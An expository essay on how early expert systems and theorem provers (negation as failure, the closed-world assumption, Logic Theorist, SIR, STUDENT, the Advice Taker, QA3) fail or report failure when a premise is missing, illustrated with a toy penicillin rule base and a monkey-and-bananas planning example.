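# How expert systems and theorem provers fail when a premise is missing, and what this suggests about modern AI

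## What a missing premise does to a reasoning program

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a computer program draws conclusions. Since the 1950s, researchers have built programs around such stores, mainly expert systems and theorem provers. An expert system performs a narrow task using rules that its builders got from human specialists. MYCIN, for example, advised doctors on infections in the 1970s. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement from premises its user supplies. A premise is anything the program takes as given, whether a fact, an axiom or a rule.

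The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) recounts how EQP, a theorem prover for equations, settled a question that Robbins, Huntington and Tarski had all failed to answer: whether every Robbins algebra (a structure defined by three short axioms) is also a Boolean algebra. EQP's users helped by also giving it a known result, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains elements x and y with x + y = x.

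Neither kind of program has anything to go on except its premises. A doctor with an incomplete chart may notice the hole, because she has seen a thousand charts. A program with eight clauses (a clause is one fact or one if-then rule) has eight clauses. People who write knowledge bases do leave things out, and what happens next depends on what they left out and on how the program treats a statement that it cannot prove. Eight clauses are enough to show this:

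```
recommend(x)  if  bacterial(x) and sensitive(x) and not allergic(x)
allergic(x)   if  reaction(x)

bacterial(Ada)    sensitive(Ada)
bacterial(Ben)    sensitive(Ben)    reaction(Ben)
sensitive(Cleo)
```

The first rule recommends penicillin for a patient whose infection is bacterial, whose throat swab grew a bacterium that penicillin kills, and who has no known allergy to the drug. The requirements after "if" are the rule's conditions. The second rule infers an allergy if the patient's record shows an earlier bad reaction to penicillin. It is an exception clause, because it blocks a recommendation the program would otherwise make. The other six clauses are facts about three patients. Ada and Ben have bacterial throat infections. Cleo has flu, which is viral; her swab grew bacteria only because she carries them harmlessly.

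Apt's *Introduction to Logic Programming* (1987) gives two readings of such a rule. Declaratively, the left side is true if everything on the right is true; procedurally, to solve the left side the program must solve everything on the right. The program reaches the right outcome for all three patients. For Ada, it looks up "bacterial" and "sensitive", finds both, and then tries to prove that she is allergic. The attempt fails because she has no recorded reaction, so the program counts "not allergic" as met and recommends penicillin. Ben's record does contain a reaction, so the program proves that he is allergic and makes no recommendation. It makes none for Cleo either, because no clause makes her infection bacterial.

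### Three deletions

Suppose first that someone forgets to enter the fact sensitive(Ada). The program finds nothing when it checks that condition, so it stops without recommending penicillin, which Ada should have. It has missed a true conclusion but has not drawn a false one.

In many systems, removing a premise from a set of true premises is guaranteed not to produce false conclusions. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states that if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. So deleting a premise never lets a monotonic prover prove anything new. If the original premises were all true and the prover is sound, meaning that its inference steps never lead from truth to falsehood, then everything it can still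 prove is true.

The penicillin program is not monotonic, though, because adding reaction(Ada) to its facts removes its recommendation for Ada. The missing sensitivity fact did no further damage only because no rule used "not sensitive" as a condition. If the program also had a rule that recommended a reserve antibiotic when the infection is bacterial and not sensitive to penicillin, the same omission would make it recommend a drug Ada does not need.

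If we next restore Ada's fact and delete the allergy rule, the knowledge base still records Ben's earlier reaction but no longer connects a reaction with an allergy. The program tries to prove that Ben is allergic, finds no clause to establish it, counts "not allergic" as met, and recommends penicillin to a man who may react badly to it. Every clause left in the knowledge base is true, and the output for Ben has the same form as the output for Ada.

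The last deletion removes only the condition "bacterial(x)" from the first rule. Cleo's swab is sensitive and she has no allergy, so the program recommends penicillin for her flu. Deleting a condition differs from deleting a whole clause because it makes the rule cover more patients, which is a stronger claim. That claim is false, since a sensitive swab and no allergy are not sufficient grounds for penicillin. A false premise leads to false conclusions in any logic, including monotonic ones. If the rule required a negative allergy test instead of "not allergic", and Cleo had one on file, the program would still recommend penicillin. The difficulty of writing down every condition that an action needs is called the qualification problem.

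*Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives the general result for rules without "not". A sound proof procedure produces a wrong answer only if it used a false clause, and it fails to produce a right answer only if a clause is missing. Cleo's case fits the first half and Ada's the second. Ben's fits neither, since the program reached a wrong answer from true clauses alone. This was possible because the rule contains "not" and the program denies a statement when it fails to prove it.

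### Failure to prove as a ground for denial

Treating missing facts as false spares a database from having to list every negative fact, though it may look reckless. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) gives the example of a database of four teachers and three students that lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. A query for the teachers who do not teach student B returns nobody under ordinary logic, because the two teachers with no entry for B can't be proven not to teach B. To get the expected answer, the database would also have to list the eight pairs in which no teaching takes place. In a database of realistic size, the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. An airline, for example, would have to list every flight it does not operate.

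Reiter's remedy is the closed-world assumption, which applies where "no proof of a positive ground literal exists". A positive ground literal is a simple statement about named individuals, without "not", such as allergic(Ben). If the knowledge base does not prove such a statement, the program assumes that the statement is false. The answers to a question are then whatever follows from the knowledge base together with the negations of all these unproved statements. Reiter contrasted this with the open-world assumption, under which the program gives only answers it can prove from the knowledge base itself, and anything else remains unknown.

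He acknowledged that the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and added that we could not use it if we did not know whether a certain teacher taught a certain student. That presumption is fair for an airline's own timetable but plainly not for a patient's allergies, and the program cannot tell the two situations apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. In a strong sense of "know", the agent does not know this, because the agent would tell the client the same thing if a clerk had accidentally deleted such a flight.

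The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database's only statement is "a has property P or b has property P". The database proves neither half, so the assumption treats both as false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this never happens in a consistent Horn database, where no rule has alternatives in its conclusion or "not" among its conditions. The penicillin rule is not a Horn rule. In logical terms, it means that a patient with a bacterial infection and a sensitive swab either is allergic or should get penicillin. For Ada, the knowledge base proves neither alternative, so the closed-world assumption, applied to everything at once, would treat both as false.

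The program avoids the contradiction because it settles the allergy first and only then applies the rule. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described this way of working: a theorem prover for Horn clauses with one extra inference rule, by which the program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. He justified the extra rule by what he called the completed database. Its idea is that the writer of a knowledge base means the clauses about a property to be the whole definition of that property. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, from the same textbook, spells out the construction. If the clauses for a statement a have the condition parts b₁ to bₙ, the completion is

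a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ,

so that a is true exactly when at least one of the b's is. A statement with no clauses at all gets the completion a ↔ false.

When the allergy rule is present, the completed knowledge base contains "a patient is allergic if and only if the record shows a reaction". When the rule is missing, as in Ben's case, the completion for every patient is "allergic ↔ false", which means that nobody is allergic to penicillin. Deleting the rule therefore adds a false general claim that no one wrote, instead of leaving the question of allergies open.

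Defaults save users work. In one example from the artint.info chapter, a user describes a house's wiring by naming only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken, and the program infers the rest. But exceptions to defaults can have their own exceptions, so a missing clause can make the program either draw a false conclusion or miss a true one. In another example, a beach resort allows swimming by default, a resort on an enclosed bay near a big city does not, and British Columbia is exempt from the city exception. Without the clause about cities, the program would conclude that swimming is allowed at resorts where it isn't, and without the clause about British Columbia, it would miss some resorts there that do allow it.

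### Searches that never end

Both ideas depend on the absence of a proof, which a program cannot always establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prover's search ends when it finds a proof, detects that no proof exists, or runs out of resources. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and relations between objects, a prover cannot always reach the second outcome, because whether a conclusion follows from given premises is only semi-decidable. A complete search method will find a proof if one exists, given enough time and memory, but it may run forever if none exists, and no general method can detect every such case.

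One careless rule can make a program run forever. Suppose the penicillin program also has a rule that a patient is allergic if the patient's mother is allergic. To determine whether Ada is allergic, the program must then check her mother, her mother's mother, and so on without end. A person sees at once that this will never produce an answer, but the program keeps running. After an hour with no output, it looks just like a prover halfway through a long proof that it will eventually complete.

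Reiter's assumption and Clark's rule give different results here. No proof of Ada's allergy exists, so the closed-world assumption implies that she is not allergic. But the search for a proof never ends, so negation as failure yields no conclusion. For this reason Apt rejects the closed-world assumption as "ineffective", meaning that no procedure can carry it out in general, and turns to negation as failure, which is weaker but can be executed by a machine. Clark had shown that when the search for a statement fails after finitely many steps, its negation follows from the completed program. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for Horn clause programs, so for these programs the rule yields exactly the negations that follow from the completed program.

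At least one early program printed different messages for an exhausted search and an interrupted one. Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* describes QA3, a question-answering program from the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. It stored facts as axioms and treated each question as a theorem. It first tried to prove the statement, to answer YES, and then its negation, to answer NO. If both attempts failed without reaching a time or space limit, QA3 printed INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION. Since its method was complete, this meant that neither answer followed from the axioms. If either attempt hit a limit, it printed NO PROOF FOUND, and the user could tell it to continue. Green's example of insufficient information is a question about a property R that no stored statement mentions. With the rule about mothers, QA3 would reach its limit and correctly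 print NO PROOF FOUND.

### Three levels of report

We can grade any reasoning program by how much users can learn from its output about a missing premise. At level 1, the program fails silently. At level 2, it reports that it failed but not why. At level 3, it reports which premise is missing. Because the grade describes the output, the same omission can get different grades in different programs.

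Suppose QA3 uses the penicillin rules again, but "not allergic" now needs its own proof, and someone has added two facts, that Ada has no allergy and that Cleo has none. Working through the deletions by hand gives these results.

| Missing premise | Program with negation as failure | Prover in the style of QA3 |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that Ada's bacterium is sensitive | No penicillin for Ada (level 1) | INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION for Ada (level 2) |
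| The rule that derives an allergy from a reaction | Penicillin for Ben (level 1) | INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION for Ben (level 2) |
| The condition "bacterial" | Penicillin for Cleo (level 1) | Penicillin for Cleo (level 1) |

Ada's entry under negation as failure counts as silent, even though the program asserted nothing harmful, because a doctor would take a bare "no" as a considered medical judgement and have no reason to suspect a data-entry slip. QA3 does better on two of the omissions, but it needs an extra entry for every patient without an allergy. It does no better on the missing condition, because the shortened rule gives it a valid proof.

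Level 3 takes more work, but the debugging chapter on artint.info gives a procedure for reaching it. The procedure starts with a true statement that the program cannot prove, such as recommend(Ada). It finds a rule for that statement whose conditions all hold in reality, picks a condition that the program cannot prove, and repeats the process on that condition. It stops at a statement for which no suitable clause exists, here sensitive(Ada), and prints it. For wrong answers, the chapter gives a second procedure, which traces the proof back to a rule whose conditions are all true but whose conclusion is false. In Cleo's case, it would identify the shortened rule but not the word missing from it. Ben's case needs both procedures: the wrong recommendation leads back to "not allergic", which is false, and the search for the missing proof of his allergy then ends at allergic(Ben).

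At every step, the procedure needs a person who can say which statements are true. It also has to start from an answer that somebody already knows is wrong, and nothing in the output for Ben would give anyone a reason to check it.

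## Logic Theorist, SIR and STUDENT: what early programs reported when they failed

A program's failures are easiest to study when someone already knows the right answers. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover, in 1956 and took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The book gives a proof for each theorem, so whenever the program failed on one, its builders knew that a proof existed.

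In *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957) said they wanted to learn how difficult problems can be solved at all, whether in mathematics, chess or the understanding of English prose. Bertram Raphael and Daniel Bobrow, in their 1964 doctoral theses at MIT, focused more on what a program should print when it gets stuck. Raphael's program SIR answered questions about facts that a user had typed in, and Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English.

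### The Logic Theorist

The theorems belong to propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units and joins them with ¬ ("not"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The Logic Theorist kept a list of statements that it could take as given. The list started with the axioms of *Principia*, and the experimenters could add earlier theorems from the book. To prove a new theorem, the program had four methods:

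- Substitution looks for a statement on the list that becomes the theorem when the program replaces its variables or rewrites ¬A ∨ B as A → B, which means the same.
- Detachment starts from a theorem B, finds a listed statement A → B, and leaves A to be proved.
- Forward chaining starts from a theorem A → C, finds a listed statement A → B, and leaves B → C.
- Backward chaining also starts from A → C, but finds B → C and leaves A → B.

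An early theorem in the book, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, needs only substitution. Substituting ¬p for p in the axiom (p ∨ p) → p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p, and rewriting ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p gives the theorem. The other three methods replace the theorem with a subproblem, and the program then applies the same methods to that. Subproblems produce further subproblems, so the search can grow quickly.

Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems that its builders gave it. Most of the other 14 attempts ended when the program reached a limit on time or memory. One of these was theorem 2.31, which lets the brackets in a string of "or"s move to the left: p ∨ (q ∨ r) → (p ∨ q) ∨ r. With 28 earlier theorems available, the program worked for about 23 minutes and then reported that it had exhausted its resources.

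The theorem does follow from the axioms, by a chain of three implications:

```
p ∨ (q ∨ r)  →  p ∨ (r ∨ q)
p ∨ (r ∨ q)  →  r ∨ (p ∨ q)
r ∨ (p ∨ q)  →  (p ∨ q) ∨ r
```

The second and third lines are axioms with their variables replaced. The first line combines an axiom that swaps q and r with one that allows "p or" to be put in front of both sides. Someone without a copy of *Principia* could not have learned any of this from the program's report. If the experimenters had forgotten to enter an axiom that every proof of 2.31 needs, the search would also have failed, possibly with the same message. The report is level 2 because it does not show whether the methods were too weak or a premise was missing.

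Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable in first-order logic, which is only semi-decidable, but propositional logic is decidable. An eight-row truth table covering every combination of true and false for p, q and r shows that theorem 2.31 is always true. But the table would be the same if an axiom were missing from the list, so it can't show whether the listed statements are enough to prove the theorem.

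Adding true statements to the Logic Theorist's list could make a proof harder to find, although extra premises can't make a theorem unprovable in a monotonic logic. The program needed 51,450 operations to prove theorem 2.48, ¬(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ ¬q), with all the earlier theorems on its list, but 18,558 with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

Theorem 2.16 is (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), and together with one axiom, q → (p ∨ q), it is enough for a short proof:

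1. Putting ¬q for q in the axiom gives ¬q → (p ∨ ¬q). Backward chaining then leaves ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬q.
2. By theorem 2.16 and detachment, it is enough to prove q → (p ∨ q).
3. That is the axiom itself.

The longer list included theorem 2.46, the exact statement left over after step 1. It also included dozens of statements that were no use here, and processing them took effort. Raphael (1964) noted in *SIR* that the Logic Theorist always scanned its complete list of theorems when it tried to apply a method.

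If the program had been set to stop after 30,000 operations, it would have proved theorem 2.48 from the short list of premises and failed with the long one. A program may therefore report that it has exhausted its resources because it has too few premises or too many, and a user who responds by adding premises may make the problem worse.

### SIR

SIR (Semantic Information Retriever) compared each simple English sentence a user typed with a fixed list of sentence patterns. It stored a matching statement as a link between two words, and for a matching question it ran a search procedure written for that kind of question. The program had no information about boys or tables until a user entered some, but it had built-in procedures for nine relations, which covered membership of a class, one class being included in another, two names for the same object, ownership, parts and wholes, and left-to-right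 position.

In one of Raphael's sample conversations with SIR, the user states that every keypunch operator is a girl and that any girl is an example of a person. When the user asks whether a keypunch operator is a person, SIR prints YES. It prints SOMETIMES when asked whether a person is a girl, and INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION when asked whether a monkey is a keypunch operator.

To decide whether an x is a y, SIR checks whether x and y are the same word or whether a chain of class links leads from x up to y. In either case it prints YES. If a chain leads from y up to x instead, it prints SOMETIMES. If it finds no chain in either direction, it prints INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION. It finds no chain between "keypunch operator" and "monkey" because the links above "keypunch operator" lead to "girl" and "person" but not to "monkey", and there are no links above "monkey". SIR could search all the relevant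 links, so this message meant that the search was complete, unlike the Logic Theorist's report on 2.31.

SIR could not answer "no" about the monkey because it had no special information about whether its data were complete and consistent. Raphael would have preferred a "no" in many such cases, but he concluded that a program cannot give a definite negative answer without that information. Thirteen years later, Reiter's closed-world assumption let programs answer "no" in such cases. SIR did print NO when a stored fact excluded the statement. For example, if the pad was to the right of the book, the book could not be to the right of the pad.

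INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION is still only a level 2 report, but SIR did better on questions about numbers. In another conversation, the user tells SIR that every boy is a person, that a finger is part of a hand, and that each person has two hands, then asks how many fingers John has. The user has not said what John is, so SIR prints that it does not know whether a finger is part of John. The user adds that John is a boy and asks again. This time SIR prints a question about how many fingers there are per hand. The user answers five, and SIR prints that the answer is 10.

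To answer, SIR had to find a chain of part-whole links from "finger" to John and multiply the numbers attached to them. If the chain was incomplete, SIR printed that it could not establish that fingers were part of John. If the chain was complete but one link had no number, SIR could report exactly which number was missing, because it had the two words at the ends of the link, "finger" and "hand". This was a level 3 report, and SIR produced it without a person first pointing out a wrong answer.

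SIR's procedure for positions could also identify a missing fact. A user had described a row of objects on a desk and asked for the position of the pad. SIR printed the order of an ashtray, a book, a telephone, the pad and some paper, and added that the user would have to indicate where the pencil was in relation to the ashtray. The user instead said that the book was just to the right of the ashtray. SIR could now place the pencil at the far left, because it already had the fact that the pencil was to the left of the pad, and the ashtray, book, telephone and pad were now known to be side by side, with no room for the pencil between them.

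Raphael made it a principle that SIR should give a reasonable explanation whenever it failed to act on an input. This was easier than he expected, because each search procedure seemed to have only a few possible reasons for failing, and he could write a message for each. The messages also helped him find errors in the program. He wrote that SIR "frequently told me what it was doing wrong".

A program can only report a reason for failure that its programmer thought of. Raphael claimed in his thesis abstract that SIR searched its stored facts until it "either finds the answer or determines why it cannot find the answer". Two examples from the thesis do not fully support this claim.

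When asked how many automobiles John has, SIR printed that the sentence was ambiguous and asked the user to rephrase it. "Has" is ambiguous, since John has fingers as parts of his body but would have a car as a possession. SIR chose between these meanings by checking whether its stored facts described the thing as a part or as a possession. It had no facts of either kind about automobiles, so it could not choose, and its message led the user to look for better wording when the problem was missing information.

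The other concerns a rule. Suppose a user tells SIR that an engine is part of every car and that Alfred owns a car, and then asks whether Alfred owns an engine. Raphael acknowledged that SIR could not make this kind of deduction, because it had no rule connecting parts with ownership. Following his procedure for ownership questions by hand gives the output INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION, even though the user has supplied all the facts that anyone would need. Adding more facts about Alfred's car would not change the answer, unless the user stated outright that Alfred owns an engine. The program lacked the rule, and the user could neither see that it was missing nor add it.

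Raphael could have written that rule into SIR. But for each new relation, he had to find all the existing relations that interacted with it and change their procedures too, and he judged that SIR was close to the point of diminishing returns. He proposed a more general system in which one theorem prover, patterned after the Logic Theorist, would answer all the yes-or-no questions. The system would store its rules as data, so a user could add the rule about engines without reprogramming. To avoid scanning everything, as the Logic Theorist did, the prover would start with the facts and axioms most closely related to the question and bring in others only if the first attempt failed.

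A drawback of Raphael's proposed prover was that its failures would have been less informative. It would run until it completed a proof or abandoned the attempt. If it had proved neither the statement nor its negation, its basic reply would be "insufficient information". After an abandoned search, that reply could be false, just as a report of missing premises would have been false for theorem 2.31. Green's QA3 later avoided this by printing a separate message when it reached a limit.

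### STUDENT

Bobrow's *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964) lists four criteria for judging programs that answer questions, including how much a program interacts with its user. This ranges from reporting a failure without indicating the cause or giving the user a way to help, to asking the user for specific help. The Logic Theorist's failed 23-minute attempt at theorem 2.31 would have scored badly on this criterion.

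STUDENT turned an algebra problem into a set of equations and tried to solve them. One of Bobrow's examples gives the distance from New York to Los Angeles as 3,000 miles and the average speed of a jet plane as 600 miles per hour, and asks how long the journey takes by jet. The program produced three equations, here with x as its name for the answer:

```
x = time it takes to travel from New York to Los Angeles by jet
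average speed of jet plane = 600 miles / 1 hour
distance from New York to Los Angeles = 3000 miles
```

An algebra problem given to STUDENT never mentions that distance equals speed multiplied by time, and most readers do not notice the omission. Without that premise, nothing connects the speed and the distance to x, the quantity to be found, and there are only three equations for four unknowns. STUDENT printed that the equations were insufficient to find a solution.

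STUDENT then searched its store of general facts and retrieved two about distance. One was distance = speed × time. The other related distance to gas consumption and the number of gallons used, which was no help here. STUDENT could not use the first fact immediately, because the fact referred to "speed" and the problem to the "average speed of jet plane", and the program treated these phrases as different unknowns. It guessed that they named the same quantity, made similar guesses for the time and the distance, and printed each guess as an assumption. It could then solve the equations, and it printed that the journey takes 5 hours.

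Sometimes STUDENT's equations are insufficient even though the problem statement is complete. In another of Bobrow's examples, two numbers sum to 111, one of them is consecutive to the other, and the problem asks for "the two numbers". STUDENT at first found no solution because it had not connected that phrase with "one of the numbers" and "the other number". It printed that it was trying possible idioms, restated the problem with those two phrases in place of "two numbers", and found 55 and 56. If it had asked the user for more information before trying idioms, it would have requested a fact that the problem already contained.

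If all this fails, STUDENT lists the variables in the problem and prompts the user for more information about how they are related. Suppose the store lacked distance = speed × time. The fact about gas consumption could not replace it, because that fact introduces two more unknowns. The user would then see the travel time, speed and distance listed together, and would probably supply the missing equation at once. This comes close to a level 3 report, because the program shows which quantities the missing equation should connect, even though it cannot state the equation.

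The same applies to a sentence missing from the problem itself. Bobrow also gave STUDENT a puzzle about the ages of Bill, his father and his father's uncle. The uncle is twice as old as the father, in two years the father will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. Bill is 8. If we delete the sentence about the sum, two equations remain for three ages:

uncle = 2 × father

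father + 2 = 3 × (Bill + 2)

Bill could now be 8, with a father of 28 and a great-uncle of 56, or 10, with a father of 34 and a great-uncle of 68. Unless a stored fact determined which, STUDENT would have to request another relation between the ages.

Bobrow had chosen algebra partly because equations were a good way to store this kind of information and reliable methods for solving them already existed. That choice also helped STUDENT describe its difficulty clearly, because each quantity in the problem has a name in the equations and the program could easily list those still without a value. The Logic Theorist had no comparable list. Its unfinished subproblems were only statements that might have helped with the proof, and any of them could be irrelevant or false.

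STUDENT's printed assumptions are useful because they show what the program has put in place of a missing premise, although they do not indicate that a premise is missing. In the jet problem, a user who disagrees that "speed" and "average speed of jet plane" are the same can see where the answer came from. Bobrow designed STUDENT to inform the user whenever it used stored facts or made assumptions.

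SIR did something similar with the word "has". In one conversation, it had stored that a chain is part of a bicycle and that John owns a chain. When the user then said that Dick has a chain, SIR printed that it assumed "has" meant "owns", which was right. Raphael pointed out that if the sentence about Dick had come before the one about John, SIR would have taken the chain to be part of Dick. He thought a person who had just learned the word might make the same mistake. SIR would still have printed its assumption, so the user could have corrected it.

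### Facts that had no place in the program

SIR and STUDENT could report a missing fact when they already had a place for it, such as the number on a part-whole link or a relation between listed variables. A kind of fact they could not represent left no empty place to report.

SIR rejected any sentence that fitted none of its patterns. When a user asked who was president of the United States, it printed that it did not recognize the form of the statement. Suppose a user tells SIR that John owns a book, and later that John gave the book to Jim. SIR would reject the second sentence because all its relations connected two things, while giving connects three, a limit Raphael discussed as a future extension. The rejection would warn the user at the time, but if the user then asked whether John owns a book, SIR would follow the link it had stored and print YES without mentioning the rejected sentence.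 If the user had never tried to enter that sentence, SIR would have printed the same answer with no earlier warning.

SIR could also fail silently when it lacked a fact that it was able to represent. Under what Raphael called the exception principle, SIR applied a general statement about a class to each member unless it had more specific information about that member. In his example, Tom and Harry are boys, a boy normally has two hands with five fingers each, and the user has said that Tom has nine fingers. SIR prints 9 for Tom and 10 for Harry. If the user had forgotten to mention Tom's missing finger, SIR would have printed 10 for him too. SIR requested the number of fingers per hand because it could not do the multiplication without it, but it could calculate Tom's total without knowing about the missing finger, so it would not have requested that fact. This is the same kind of failure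 as the recommendation of penicillin for Ben, even though SIR had some of the best failure messages of its time.

For STUDENT, the difference depends on what a missing fact does to the equations. Suppose the jet stops in Chicago for an hour and the person who wrote the problem left this out. The right equation for the whole journey would be

distance = speed × (time − 1 hour),

which gives 6 hours. STUDENT uses distance = speed × time and prints 5. It has as many equations as it needs, each unknown gets exactly one value, and there is nothing left to request from the user. When a whole equation is missing, the answer remains open and STUDENT can detect that. When a term is missing from an equation, the program gets a definite answer to a slightly different problem.

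The printed assumptions would not help much either. They would show that STUDENT had equated "time" with the time of the journey, which might remind a careful user that planes sometimes stop on the way. But STUDENT would accept the equation with or without the stop. To make the program check for stops, someone would have to add them to its store of general facts, and then add headwinds, detours and waiting for a runway. STUDENT would then need a value for each of these before it could solve even the simplest problem about a plane.

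## McCarthy's airport example and the problem of listing every condition

STUDENT could calculate how long a flight takes, but it could not decide how to catch one. John McCarthy had proposed a program for such decisions six years earlier, at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) called it the Advice Taker. It would choose an action by proving, from the premises in its memory, that it should take that action.

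Users would improve the Advice Taker by telling it things. McCarthy observed that programmers mostly give machines orders, while people mostly instruct each other by describing a situation and adding a few orders about what they want. A description can draw on what the listener already knows, and its meaning depends less on what came before it, so it is easy to add more later. A user of the Advice Taker could have typed in the missing rule about Alfred's engine, which a user of SIR had no way to add.

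### From the desk to the car

In McCarthy's example, someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The facts are:

```
at(I, desk)         at(desk, home)        at(car, home)
at(home, county)    at(airport, county)
walkable(home)      drivable(county)
want(at(I, airport))
```

The main rules, in words, are these:

- If two places lie within a walkable area and I am at the first, I can walk to the second.
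- If two places lie within a drivable area, the car is at the first and I am at the car, I can drive to the second.
- Once I have gone to a place, I am at that place.
- If one action leads from situation x to situation y, and another leads from y to z, then doing both in order leads from x to z.
- If x is true, a sequence of actions leads from x to something I want, and the sequence starts with action y, then do y.

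The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so from the desk I can walk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home, so from the car I can drive to the airport. Walking and then driving therefore leads from the desk to the airport. I am at the desk and want to be at the airport, so the last rule gives

do(go(desk, car, walking)).

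The program would carry out any command it deduced, so this line would make it act. If someone had forgotten to enter drivable(county), the program could not have proved that driving was possible, and it would have issued no command.

McCarthy expected the program's intelligence, "if any", to lie in choosing the list of premises rather than in the deduction. At first, the deduction routine would only write down every one-step consequence of that list, and running it on everything in memory would take far too long. For the airport, the program would first look for statements filed under the exact goal, want(at(I, airport)). Finding none, it would try the more general want(at(I, x)), which held the rules about walking and driving, and then want(x), which held the rules about sequences of actions. So a premise could be in memory but missing from the list, which never happened in SIR. If someone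 had filed the driving rule only under "car", the program might have behaved as though it had no such rule.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said the proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", then went through the airport example.

He first attacked another of McCarthy's premises, that "at" is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" meant "near", the premise would imply that everything is near everything else. McCarthy replied that he meant the relation between a place and a larger place containing it, for which the premise is true. The derivation doesn't need this premise.

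Bar-Hillel's more serious objection was that the conclusion, "walk from your desk to your car", did not really follow from the premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. The premises also left out time, although a sensible decision depends on the hour, when the traveller has to be at the airport, the distance and the speed of the car, "among thousands of other things". He thought McCarthy would have to make the argument more complex by many orders of magnitude before it was sound.

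McCarthy answered that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". He also pointed out that the program concludes only that it should walk to the car, not that it will reach the airport.

McCarthy was right that the command follows from the premises. The problem is the last rule, which makes the program take the first step of any plan that leads to the goal, whatever the plan costs and however late it is. If a user added premises about taxis, the program would also deduce a command to call one, and would carry out both commands. If a user added that the plane had left an hour ago, the program would still walk to the car, where a person would stay at the desk, because the program's logic is monotonic and a new premise can't remove a conclusion.

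Bar-Hillel also asked how the machine, even if it somehow had millions of facts in memory, would pick out the few that matter for a given problem, a question he called decisive. He noted that people often fail at this, and he did not think that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for any problem. McCarthy's first answer was to search through increasingly general headings, but he had not worked out this method and hoped to do so in another paper before programming the system.

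McCarthy had claimed that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around would already have nearly all these premises in memory. Bar-Hillel found this claim either trivial or obscure. McCarthy explained that he wanted to rule out cheating. He could have given the program the sentence "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", but then it would need a similar sentence for every other pair of places in the county. A thousand places would make 499,500 pairs, and nobody keeps all those sentences in memory.

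Oliver Selfridge, another speaker, thought Bar-Hillel was asking too much of premises in general. Selfridge said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example, and that anyone who solved them there could easily add complexity.

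### Planning with QA3

McCarthy's facts don't include times, so after the walk the program would have both at(I, desk) and at(I, car) unless something removed the old fact. The derivation also uses at(car, home) to show that I can drive once I have reached the car, but no step checks whether the car is still there.

Cordell Green, who credited the Advice Taker as the origin of his approach, dealt with this when he used QA3 for planning. In *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), he added a state to every statement that could change. For example, AT(box, place-b, s₀) means the box is at place b in the starting state s₀. An action takes one state and produces another, so climb(monkey, box, s) is the state after the monkey climbs the box in state s. To get a plan, the user asks QA3 to prove that some state exists in which the goal is true. QA3 assumes there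 is no such state and looks for a contradiction, keeping track of the state that produces it. The description of that state contains the actions that lead to it, so it serves as the plan.

One of Green's problems was a puzzle that McCarthy had invented, in which a monkey has to get bananas that hang from a ceiling out of reach. The box is movable, and the monkey can always climb it. The other axioms, put partly into English, are:

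```
1. AT(box, place-b, s0)
2. Nothing is at under-bananas in s0.
3. If b is at p in s, b is movable and nothing is at q in s,
   then b and the monkey are at q in move(monkey, b, q, s).
4. If b is at p in s and m can climb b in s,
   then b is at p and m is on b in climb(m, b, s).
5. If the box is at under-bananas in s and the monkey is on the box in s,
   then the monkey can reach the bananas in s.
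6. If m can reach z in s, then m has z in reach(m, z, s).
```

By axioms 1 to 3, pushing the box gives a state in which it is under the bananas. Call this s₁. By axiom 4, climbing the box in s₁ gives a state s₂ in which the box is still under the bananas and the monkey is on it. Axiom 5 then makes the bananas reachable in s₂, and axiom 6 gives a state in which the monkey has them. QA3 answered yes, with the state

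reach(monkey, bananas, climb(monkey, box, move(monkey, box, under-bananas, s₀))).

Read from the inside out, this means push the box, climb it and reach.

If we delete "b is at p" from the conclusion of axiom 4, nothing establishes where the box is in s₂. People hardly notice the deleted words, because boxes don't normally move when someone climbs them. The box is under the bananas in s₁, but the monkey isn't on it yet. Axiom 5 needs the box under the bananas and the monkey on the box in the same state, and no other axiom supplies this, so QA3 can no longer prove that the monkey can get the bananas. It would probably print NO PROOF FOUND, a level 2 report, because it could keep considering longer and longer series of pushes until it reached a limit.

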